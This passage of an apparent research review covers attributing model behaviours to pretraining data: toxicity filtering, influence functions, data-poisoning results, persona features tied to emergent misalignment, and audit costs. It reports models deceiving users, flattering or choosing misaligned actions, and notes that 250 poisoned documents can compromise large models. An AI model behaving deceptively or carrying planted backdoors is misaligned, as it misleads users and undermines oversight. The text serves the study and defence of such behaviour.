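Results from experiments with toxic text also depend on what is measured. Coalson and colleagues trained models of 160 million to 1.2 billion parameters on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In one version, they substituted clean text for every document that an automatic classifier rated even mildly toxic. They then sampled 25 continuations from each model for each prompt they used from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set for provoking toxic language.

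The main measure is the toxicity score of the worst of the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Filtering lowered it by 36% to 39%, depending on the model. The share of prompts with at least one clearly toxic continuation fell from 56% to 30% for the smallest model and from 59% to 36% for the 1-billion-parameter model. Toxic documents therefore cause a good part of the toxic language, but a lot remains without them. The same classifier chose the documents and scored the continuations, which makes filtering look more effective. With a different classifier, trained to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotyping, the main measure fell by only 26% for the 1-billion-parameter model.

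*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts of toxic text from the forum 4chan. The toxic share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. Models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising toxicity. A moderate amount also improved scores on a test of general knowledge, although some of that gain may come from the extra training, since the model with 25% toxic text trained on about a third more text in total than the model with none.

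The two experiments are compatible because recognising toxic text and producing it are different abilities. A model that can recognise toxicity may also be easier to train to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models pretrained on filtered data and then fine-tuned for safety were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers than models pretrained on unfiltered data. Toxic documents in the pretraining data may therefore make a model more toxic before safety fine-tuning but safer after it.

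### Searching a corpus for the sources of toxicity

All of these comparisons tested a kind of text that researchers already suspected. Coalson and colleagues also tried to find the responsible documents without choosing a kind of text in advance. They used *influence functions*, a form of gradient-based attribution that estimates how a model's output would change if a training example had slightly more weight. They scored every document by its estimated effect on the probability of a set of toxic continuations, removed the highest-scoring documents, and retrained a 160-million-parameter model from scratch.

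Removing up to 10% of the training documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text and 13% less accurate at guessing the last word of a passage. Telling how much of these changes came from training on less text would require removing the same number of documents at random.

Filtering documents with the classifier reduced toxicity more than removing half of them by influence score, and did almost no damage to the model. For this behaviour, a classifier that needs little compute found the cause better than influence estimates did. This may not hold for behaviours whose sources are harder to recognise.

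#### Why whole documents were the wrong unit

Part of the problem was that whole documents were scored. A document's influence score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so a long document can score high because it has many ordinary tokens with small scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that document A has ten abusive words that each score 1, and its other words score zero. Document B has 2,000 harmless words that each score 0.01. A's total is 10 and B's is 20, so the harmless document ranks higher. Coalson and colleagues found that many high-scoring documents owed their scores to punctuation and common words like "the".

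They made several changes to correct this.

1. They subtracted each token's estimated effect on harmless continuations from its effect on toxic ones, which reduces the scores of words that help with any text.
2. They scored tokens instead of documents and treated the top 1% as suspect.
3. They gave priority to documents with many suspect tokens, since a single high score is often an accident.
4. They added the neighbouring tokens and stopped when they had selected 2% of all tokens.

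They then trained new models on the full corpus with a different objective. Normal training raises the probability of every token in the text. Their objective raises the probability of ordinary tokens and lowers the probability of the selected ones:

loss = −(sum of log p over ordinary tokens) + λ × (sum of log p over selected tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gives to a token, and λ, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. Since training minimises the loss, the plus sign makes the model learn to avoid the selected tokens.

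This worked far better than removing documents. The average worst toxicity score fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 in models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. For the 160-million-parameter model, that share went from 56% to 5%. But the models became worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising by 4% for the smallest and 29% for the largest. Measures of subtler, implicit toxicity fell by a factor of only 2.2 to 2.4 in the 1-billion-parameter model that Coalson and colleagues report in detail. Matlin and colleagues therefore overstate the drop in implicit toxicity when they describe explicit and implicit toxicity as falling 4 to 10 times.

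The method clearly found tokens that are useful for reducing toxicity. But an auditor wants to know how the model would behave if it had never seen those tokens, and training it to avoid them does not show this, because the model still learns a great deal from them. Suppose a model has learned an insult from a hundred documents and the search finds only ten. Removing those ten would change little, because the model would still learn the insult from the other ninety, whereas penalising the insult in those ten could train the model to avoid it everywhere.

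Another experiment by Coalson and colleagues suggests that the penalty worked partly in this way. They estimated the direction in a model's activations that separates toxic from harmless prompts. Pushing a penalised model's activations backwards along that direction made almost all its output toxic. The model had evidently learned to suppress toxic language but could still produce it when the suppression failed. Their main comparison does not include a model trained without the selected tokens, which would have measured the tokens' causal effect.

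The experiment therefore shows that a score for a whole document can miss a harmful passage inside it. A coefficient for a whole website can likewise hide opposite or diluted effects among its pages. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scoring tokens and how much from penalising them.

#### Finding toxic text with a smaller model

A small model was enough for the search. Coalson and colleagues selected tokens with each of their models and used each selection to train the others. When a model was trained using another model's selection instead of its own, the average worst score changed by at most 0.044, on a scale where an ordinary model scores about 0.57. The smallest model's selections often worked as well as those of a model 7.5 times its size.

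Using a smaller model also made the search much cheaper. Scoring a billion tokens took 145 H100-hours with the largest model and 7.5 with the smallest, after some other reductions in computation. With the smallest model, the search would cost about $21 per billion tokens, or $41,000 for a corpus of 2 trillion, which a developer could easily afford.

The toxicity results are encouraging, but toxicity is probably an easy case. Small models produce toxic language readily, and much of it contains the same words whatever the model's size. The rankings of bad advice that Paulo and colleagues obtained from different models agreed much less. Two proxies could also select different tokens and still reduce toxicity equally well, so similar results don't prove that they identified the same causes. Matlin and colleagues add that all the transfer tests between models trained from scratch used one sample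 of OpenWebText. They leave open whether the findings would carry over to another corpus, and whether the method would outperform a low-compute token classifier once the compute used for the search is included.

### When a few hundred documents are enough

Some harmful behaviours can come from very few pretraining documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of every size it tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The smallest models trained on 6 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. If documents average 500 tokens, about one document in 48,000 was malicious for the smallest models and one in 2 million for the largest.

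If the same number of documents affects a small model and a large one, an auditor can test a suspect set on the small model as a proxy for the large one. By the usual rule for estimating training cost, a run with 600 million parameters and 6 billion tokens costs about $42, while one with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens costs about $40,000. An auditor could repeat the small run hundreds of times for the price of the large one.

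A random sample of 6 billion tokens from the larger corpus would include only about six of the 250 suspect documents. The auditor would have to keep all 250 and sample the rest, which requires already knowing which documents are suspect. Searching for unknown ones requires training proxy models on nearly the whole corpus, at about $1,800 per run for a model with 600 million parameters trained on 260 billion tokens.

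The result also means that a group's share of the training text can be the wrong input for a surrogate. If an auditor fits a linear surrogate to small runs in which the 250 documents make up 0.002% of the tokens, it would predict an effect 43 times smaller in the larger corpus, where they make up about 0.00005%. Yet the documents compromised the larger models about as effectively as the smaller ones. For a behaviour like this, the surrogate should use the number of documents instead.

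Coarse groups do badly for a related reason. Suppose the 250 documents are spread evenly over 50 websites and an auditor removes one website at a time. Every run still contains 245 of them. If 245 are enough to produce the behaviour, removing any one website changes nothing, and all 50 coefficients will be close to zero.

However, an attacker designs malicious documents to have a strong and consistent effect. Ordinary forum posts that happen to encourage flattery are more varied, so a model may need many more of them to learn the behaviour. From the count, we know that a tiny part of a corpus can be responsible for a behaviour, but not how often this happens by accident.

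### Persona features and web documents

The evidence is weaker for the theory that emergent misalignment brings out a character the model learned in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for web documents that might be the source of such characters.

Vetter and colleagues studied four open models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters. They read the models' activations with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They compared models fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice, and picked out features that were more active in the misaligned models.

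To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them in models that had not become misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a feature that responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil" produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on harmful advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. Weakening some of the features also made misaligned models behave almost normally again. Together, these results are good evidence that the features help control the behaviour.

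Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated the features. The top pages often described fictional villains, domination or abuse. Others had only a sarcastic tone or a focus on getting round restrictions. Many came from fan sites, blogs and opinion columns.

This ranking shows which text a feature responds to, not which text created it. For example, a feature that recognises French would respond strongly to a French page published after the model's training ended. The developers have not disclosed the models' pretraining data, so the pages came instead from the web portion of the open Dolma 3 collection. Some of the top pages may not have been in any of the models' training sets.

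Vetter and colleagues tested the link by fine-tuning models on the pages they had found. The original human-written text, lightly cleaned up and paired with suitable questions, did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages raised the rate to 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random pages gave 4.0% at the same learning rate. Both the subject matter and the form of the training text therefore seem to affect misalignment.

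Neither result shows what such pages do in pretraining. A model that already has a villainous character may need only a few well-formed examples to adopt it as the assistant. That would explain why the synthetic answers worked, but not much about where the character came from. The direct test is to pretrain models with and without the pages, then fine-tune both on harmful advice. Vetter and colleagues say they could not afford this test, so their study did not confirm the link with a pretraining run. One pair of runs at the size Tice and colleagues used would cost about $110,000. The test might also show no effect, because villain stories are common on the web and others could take the place of those removed.

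The table lists the evidence, with the strongest causal tests first. "Confirmed" refers to the whole set of documents the researchers changed, not to any individual document in it.

| Behaviour | Method | Largest model | Did retraining confirm the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of hazardous biology | Removed documents found by technical terms and a classifier | 6.9 billion | Yes, with similar results from four filters |
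| Compromise by malicious documents | Added 250 documents to the training data | 13 billion | Yes, but the researchers planted the cause |
| Choosing misaligned actions | Removed text about AI | 6.9 billion | Yes before fine-tuning, with one run per condition |
| Choosing aligned actions | Added documents about well-behaved AI systems | 6.9 billion | Yes before and after later training, with one run per condition |
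| Choosing misaligned actions | Added documents about badly behaved AI systems | 6.9 billion | Unclear, since the small effect reversed after later training |
| Toxic language | Removed documents that a classifier flagged | 1.2 billion | Partly, since much of the toxicity remained |
| Recognising toxic language | Added toxic forum posts | 1 billion | Yes for recognition, which is not the same as producing toxic text |
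| Toxic language | Removed documents with the highest influence scores | 160 million | Weakly, and large removals damaged the model |
| Toxic language | Penalised tokens selected by influence scores | 1.2 billion | No, because the models still trained on the tokens |
| Emergent misalignment | Ranked web pages by how strongly they activated persona features | 27 billion | No pretraining test |

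## How accurate must a surrogate be to support an audit?

The accuracy an audit needs depends on its conclusion. A rough ranking of web pages is enough to decide which to read first, but not to tell a developer to delete a source or to tell the public that a model would have been honest without that source. An auditor might make four kinds of claim about pretraining data.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
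|---|---|---|
| Inspection: these documents deserve a closer look | A ranking that finds responsible documents more often than a cheap alternative such as keyword search | Whether the documents had any effect |
| Contribution: this group made the behaviour more likely | Repeated runs with and without the group, and control runs that omit random text | Why the group had this effect |
| Prevention: without this group, the model would not have shown the behaviour | Runs that make exactly this removal at the target's size and bring the behaviour below a stated limit | Whether another removal would also have worked |
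| Exclusion: nothing else in the corpus contributed | A low upper limit on the effect of all other data, including combinations | Causes that the chosen groups conceal |

Matlin and colleagues set out a similar ladder of evidence for developers who want to choose better training data. They separate five questions: which data contributed, what might explain the contribution, whether the relationship predicts new outcomes, whether changing the data helps, and how the data shape the model's internal computation. Answering one does not answer the others. Attribution scores can support an inspection claim, but contribution and prevention claims need a comparison in which only the suspect data change. None of the five questions covers an exclusion claim, probably because developers looking for useful data don't need one.

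A claim must also be specific about which change to the training data it covers. Matlin and colleagues point out that removing a document, giving it slightly less weight and replacing one mixture with another are different changes, so an estimate for one can't be used to answer a question about another. A metagradient estimates the effect of slightly changing a weight, and a mixture surrogate estimates the effect of replacing one mixture with another.

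A surrogate can also rank groups correctly but get the sign or size of their effects wrong, and Matlin and colleagues want researchers to report these errors separately. Suppose groups A, B and C raise the rate of agreement with false claims by 3, 2 and 1 percentage points, and a surrogate predicts effects of 1, 0 and −1. The rank correlation is 1, yet the auditor would wrongly conclude that B has no effect and that C lowers the rate. Errors in size matter most when the goal is to prevent the behavior. If a model agrees with false claims on 12% of prompts and the developer's limit is 3%, a predicted fall of 10 points would suggest that removing the group is enough. If the surrogate overstates effects by 50%, the true fall is 6.7 points and the rate is still 5.3%.

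### What a correlation means for a decision

Most tests of surrogates report a correlation, which is hard to judge on its own. It helps to ask how often the surrogate would put two data choices in the right order. If the predicted and actual outputs are jointly normal with correlation r, the probability for a random pair is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The formula comes from Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For jointly normal data, τ = (2/π) arcsin(r), which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) credits to Greiner. The two shares add to 1, so the share in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

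| Correlation | What the test compared | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Random subsets of ImageNet, scored with TRAK | 57% |
| 0.59 | The best quarter of data mixtures, predicted by merging | 70% |
| 0.81 | All data mixtures, predicted by merging | 80% |
| 0.97 | Random 1% removals from a fine-tuning set, predicted by metagradients | 92% |

These are rank correlations, but r in the formula is an ordinary correlation. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives the conversion, rank correlation = (6/π) arcsin(r/2). Applying it changes the percentages in the table by less than one percentage point.

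At an LDS of 0.21, the surrogate is only slightly better than a coin toss at ordering two training sets by output. Even at 0.97 it reverses about one pair in 13, although most of those pairs have nearly equal outputs, so the errors would matter little to an auditor. These rates apply to comparisons between whole training sets, so an LDS of 0.97 does not mean that the surrogate correctly identifies the more influential of two documents 92% of the time.

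An average over pairs is also a poor measure of how well a surrogate identifies rare causes. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 groups are responsible for a behaviour, and a surrogate ranks the other 995 perfectly but puts the responsible five last instead of first. Only 4,975 of the 499,500 pairs are in the wrong order, so the surrogate gets 99% of pairs right and has a rank correlation of 0.97, but it is useless for the audit. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes joint normality, which rules out the case an auditor is looking for, where a few extreme groups behave differently from all the others.

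Real surrogates become less accurate at the extremes, as the two merging results in the table show. Merging does not explain the drop, because *Decouple Searching from Training* also found one for separately trained small runs, whose correlation fell from 0.82 overall to 0.57 among the best quarter of mixtures. An auditor should therefore test how often a surrogate finds planted causes of realistic size, since a surrogate can have a high average correlation and still find none of them.

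### Screening a thousand groups

Suppose an auditor's surrogate flags 90% of the responsible groups and 5% of the harmless ones. With 5 responsible groups among 1,000, the expected result is

- 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 responsible groups flagged
- 0.05 × 995 = about 50 harmless groups flagged

The *precision*, the share of flagged groups that are responsible, is 4.5 / 54, or about 8%. So about 11 of every 12 flagged groups would be harmless, even though the surrogate correctly leaves 95% of the harmless groups unflagged. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% raises the precision to 31%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises the precision to 82%.

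A precision of 8% is still useful for inspection. The flagged groups are about 17 times as likely to be responsible as groups chosen at random, and the auditor has 54 to examine instead of 1,000. It also takes fewer runs to accept some false alarms at this stage. A false-alarm rate of 5% corresponds to a threshold of 1.64 standard errors, and 90% detection requires a true effect 1.28 standard errors above the threshold. For an effect one tenth as large as the standard deviation between runs,

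m = (2 × (1.64 + 1.28) × 10)² = about 3,400 runs

Detecting an effect of this size took 11,400 runs at the stricter threshold from the earlier example of splitting groups, which limited the chance of any false alarm to 5%.

The 90% detection rate depends on the proxies responding to the groups as the target does. If one in five responsible groups had no effect on the proxies, the screen would flag those groups only by chance, and detection would fall to 73%.

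Groups that pass the screen may still contribute to the behaviour. Even at 90% detection, the chance of flagging all five responsible groups is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. Small effects can also add up. If the standard deviation between runs is one percentage point, the standard error for each group is about 0.034 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error for the total effect of the 946 unflagged groups is √946 times as large, or about one point. Together, these groups could account for two points of the behaviour without any of them looking suspicious.

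A successful removal also would not prove that nothing else contributed, since a behaviour may need two kinds of text, as in the earlier example of deception that required both certain stories and certain dialogues. An auditor can justifiably claim only that no other group has an effect above a stated size when tested on its own.

### What a confirming round adds

The auditor can retest the 54 flagged groups with branch runs, which restart the target model from a late checkpoint with changed data. These runs avoid much of the error from using a smaller model. The auditor should also estimate the size of each effect from the new runs alone. A harmless group passes the first threshold only if chance inflates its estimated effect, so the first estimates for flagged groups are too high on average.

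Suppose the confirming round has a false-alarm rate of 1% and detects 90% of the responsible groups that reach it. About 4 responsible groups and 0.5 harmless ones remain, and the precision rises from 8% to 89%. But the chance that all five responsible groups survive both rounds falls from 59% to 35%. The confirming round makes a contribution claim much safer and an exclusion claim weaker. (This assumes that the two rounds make independent errors. If a group has a real effect on harmless small talk that the measure mistakes for flattery, both rounds will probably flag it.)

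The size of the effects an audit can detect depends on how the branches are designed. With 200 branches, the auditor could omit one suspect group at a time, three times each, and use the remaining 38 branches as controls. This would reliably detect effects of about 2.2 times the standard deviation between branches. Alternatively, each branch could omit half of the suspect groups in a balanced pattern, so that every group is absent from 100 branches. A regression could then detect effects of about half a standard deviation at the same cost. However, every estimate would describe a corpus without half of the suspect groups, where redundant groups can look more important than they were in the full corpus.

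By the usual rule, training a 7-billion-parameter model on a branch of 50 billion tokens costs about $4,000, so 200 branches cost about $800,000. The branches test only documents that come after the checkpoint, so a group whose influence came earlier may fail the test. The auditor could raise a group's share in the branch to make its effect easier to detect, but the result would then show the effect of adding text, not removing it.

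### The average run and the released model

A datamodel predicts an average over seeds, so even a perfect one can leave it uncertain whether removing data would have prevented a particular released model's behavior. Suppose 25 of 100 models trained on the full corpus with different seeds deceive users, including the released model, compared with 9 of 100 trained without a suspect group of data. If someone retrained the same 100 seeds without the group, at most 9 of the original 25 could still deceive, so the removal would have prevented deception in at least 16 of them (64%). It might have prevented it in all 25, because the 9 could be models that were honest before. The auditor can only say that the removal would have fixed the released model with a probability between 64% and 100%, and more runs with new seeds would not narrow this range.

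To narrow it, the auditor has to repeat the released model's training run with the same randomness, or branch from one of its checkpoints. *MAGIC* notes that one can also get the average from a method that is accurate for single models, by applying it to several seeds and averaging the results.

### Do attribution methods agree with one another?

An auditor without enough compute for retraining might check whether several less compute-intensive methods agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods that score documents using gradients, a model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents per model.

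One study tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that use the same kind of information. Between methods that use different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one used shared words and the other used text embeddings. Gradient and embedding scores were almost uncorrelated across the full set of documents. The pattern was much the same for every base model, so it probably reflects the methods themselves.

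This study measures how well the methods agree, not how accurate they are, because it did not compare their scores with the results of retraining. But when two methods give unrelated rankings, at least one must predict the results of retraining poorly. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. An auditor should therefore name the method before seeing any results.

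Repeating the same method isn't enough to check its rankings. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models that learn from synthetic tables, where the researchers know which process generated each training task. Across seeds and checkpoints, ranking stability was between 0.70 and 0.85, depending on the method. Pooling the scores by generating process raised this only to between 0.72 and 0.91. Two methods that each gave stable rankings could still disagree about which tasks mattered.

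The best evidence about accuracy comes from experiments in which the researchers know the right answer. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so it could have learned each fact only from certain documents. When one document taught a fact, TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught it, fewer than 10% of them were among TRAK's top 50. The score of a more elaborate influence-function method fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that looked like the test question but concerned something else reduced TRAK's success almost to zero, while an ordinary keyword search did well throughout.

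Part of the trouble was that the usual gradient for a token contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the trained model gives to that token. If the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the key word with a probability of 0.99, this factor makes the word's gradient a hundred times smaller, and dozens of irrelevant words outweigh it. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the share of responsible documents found rose by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points across their tests, depending on the method.

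The change to the gradient was also checked by retraining on a different set of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 8% with the usual calculation and by 40% without the factor. A small choice inside one method can therefore determine whether an auditor finds the cause. The invented facts were an easy case for keyword search because each one contained distinctive words, which a habit such as flattery lacks.

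*LoRIF* gives an example closer to a safety audit. For many queries, two gradient methods independently ranked at the top a fine-tuning example in which an assistant writes a discriminatory monologue because the user has set it in a fictional future. A method that compares internal states did not retrieve it. The example deserves inspection, but *LoRIF* searched for cases where the gradient methods agreed and the other method disagreed. The agreement is also weak confirmation, since the two gradient methods share most of their assumptions.

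### A budget for auditing a 7-billion-parameter model

Suppose an auditor combines these pieces to audit an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. One full training run costs about $320,000 at the prices used above. The behaviour being audited is agreement with false claims, which already appears in models with 1 billion parameters. To form the groups, the auditor could start with the 576 combinations of 24 topics and 24 formats in a sample protocol by Matlin and colleagues, then split the largest until there are 1,000.

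| Step | Training | Cost | How well tested is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test saved checkpoints to see when the behaviour appears | None | Under $1,000 | Routine, but shows only the timing |
| Check that the proxies respond to data, at three learning rates | 30 proxies, 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | $7,000 | Tested for benchmark scores |
| Screen 1,000 groups | 3,400 proxies of the same kind | $0.8 million | Tested with up to 288 groups, on ordinary losses and benchmarks |
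| Confirm about 54 suspects | 200 branches of 50 billion tokens | $0.8 million | Late runs have sometimes disagreed with full runs |
| Find the responsible documents in the confirmed groups | One metagradient through a branch, then nine branches | $50,000 | Metagradients tested on language models only in fine-tuning |
| Retrain without the confirmed documents | Nine full runs | $2.9 million | A direct test, but sensitive only to large effects |
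| Total | | $4.5 million | There appears to be no public test of the whole procedure |

The first five steps cost about $1.6 million and could support a contribution claim, limited to late training. A prevention claim needs the full runs: three on the original corpus, three without the confirmed documents, and three with the same amount of text removed at random. Matlin and colleagues suggest at least three seeds for each version of the data. With three, the audit can reliably detect only effects at least about 2.4 times the standard deviation between runs. Matlin and colleagues would also require that general accuracy fall by no more than about half a point. This is a sensible rule for audits because a model that has become worse at everything may also flatter less.

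The budget is probably too low. In *Decouple Searching from Training*, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens took 46 hours on an H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, while the usual rule predicts about 14 hours. Tice and colleagues' runs took about a quarter longer than the rule predicts, so the true cost could be between about a quarter higher and three times the budget. If the behaviour appears only after fine-tuning, repeating that stage for all the proxies and branches adds about $0.2 million.

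The screen is the weakest step. Each proxy trains on 0.5% of the target's tokens, so it will miss a behaviour that depends on a few hundred documents. There's also no evidence yet that a surrogate fitted to 1-billion-parameter models ranks the causes of flattery correctly for a model seven times as large. Before trusting the procedure, an auditor could plant a known cause in a small corpus and run every step without telling the analysts where the cause is. Repeating this with causes of different sizes and degrees of redundancy would measure the detection and false-alarm rates, which the screening example assumed.

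### What the auditor needs from the developer

The screen requires the corpus, its division into sources and the training code. Branch runs also require checkpoints that include the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. Without these averages, the branch starts with a disturbance that the original run didn't have. Metagradients and exact reruns of one model also require the document order. If the behaviour appears after fine-tuning, the auditor also needs the fine-tuning data and settings.

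Most developers who publish a model's parameters do not provide this. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined what 41 model releases disclosed about pretraining. Of the 27 that published the parameters but not the full training process, none gave enough information to reproduce the data, and none released the training code. All 14 fully open releases did both, although only three reported how much of the text came from each domain.

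Several open models are suitable for at least part of the audit. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at 391 billion and 3,896 billion tokens, so an auditor could branch from early or late in that run. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 32 checkpoints each from this model and from Pythia 6.9B, an older open model. Pythia also has 160-million-parameter versions trained with different starting parameters and data orders, which an auditor could use to estimate seed noise in pretraining with little compute.

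*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used public OLMo 3 checkpoints to track how safety changed between training stages. It cautions that the branches it compared differed in both data and training objective, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of training the model to reason. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a release that includes all the training datasets, the code and the major intermediate checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) provides checkpoints from every major stage, the data mixtures and the code for a 16-billion-parameter model that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token.

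Even with all the files, an auditor usually cannot repeat a run exactly. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results, and the order can vary between chips. Gensyn's *OPEN-1B* (2026) fixes the order so that anyone can replay any training step on a single ordinary machine and get exactly the same parameters. The company has released the full dataset, every checkpoint and the tools for checking them. With these, an auditor could rule out undisclosed training data, and could retrain the model without certain documents while holding all randomness fixed. The model has only 1 billion parameters, which makes it suitable for testing the audit procedure but limits the behaviours one could study.

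Only the developer of a closed model has its corpus, data order and checkpoints. An outside auditor can measure the model's behaviour, but needs the developer's cooperation to attribute that behaviour to particular pretraining data by any of these methods.
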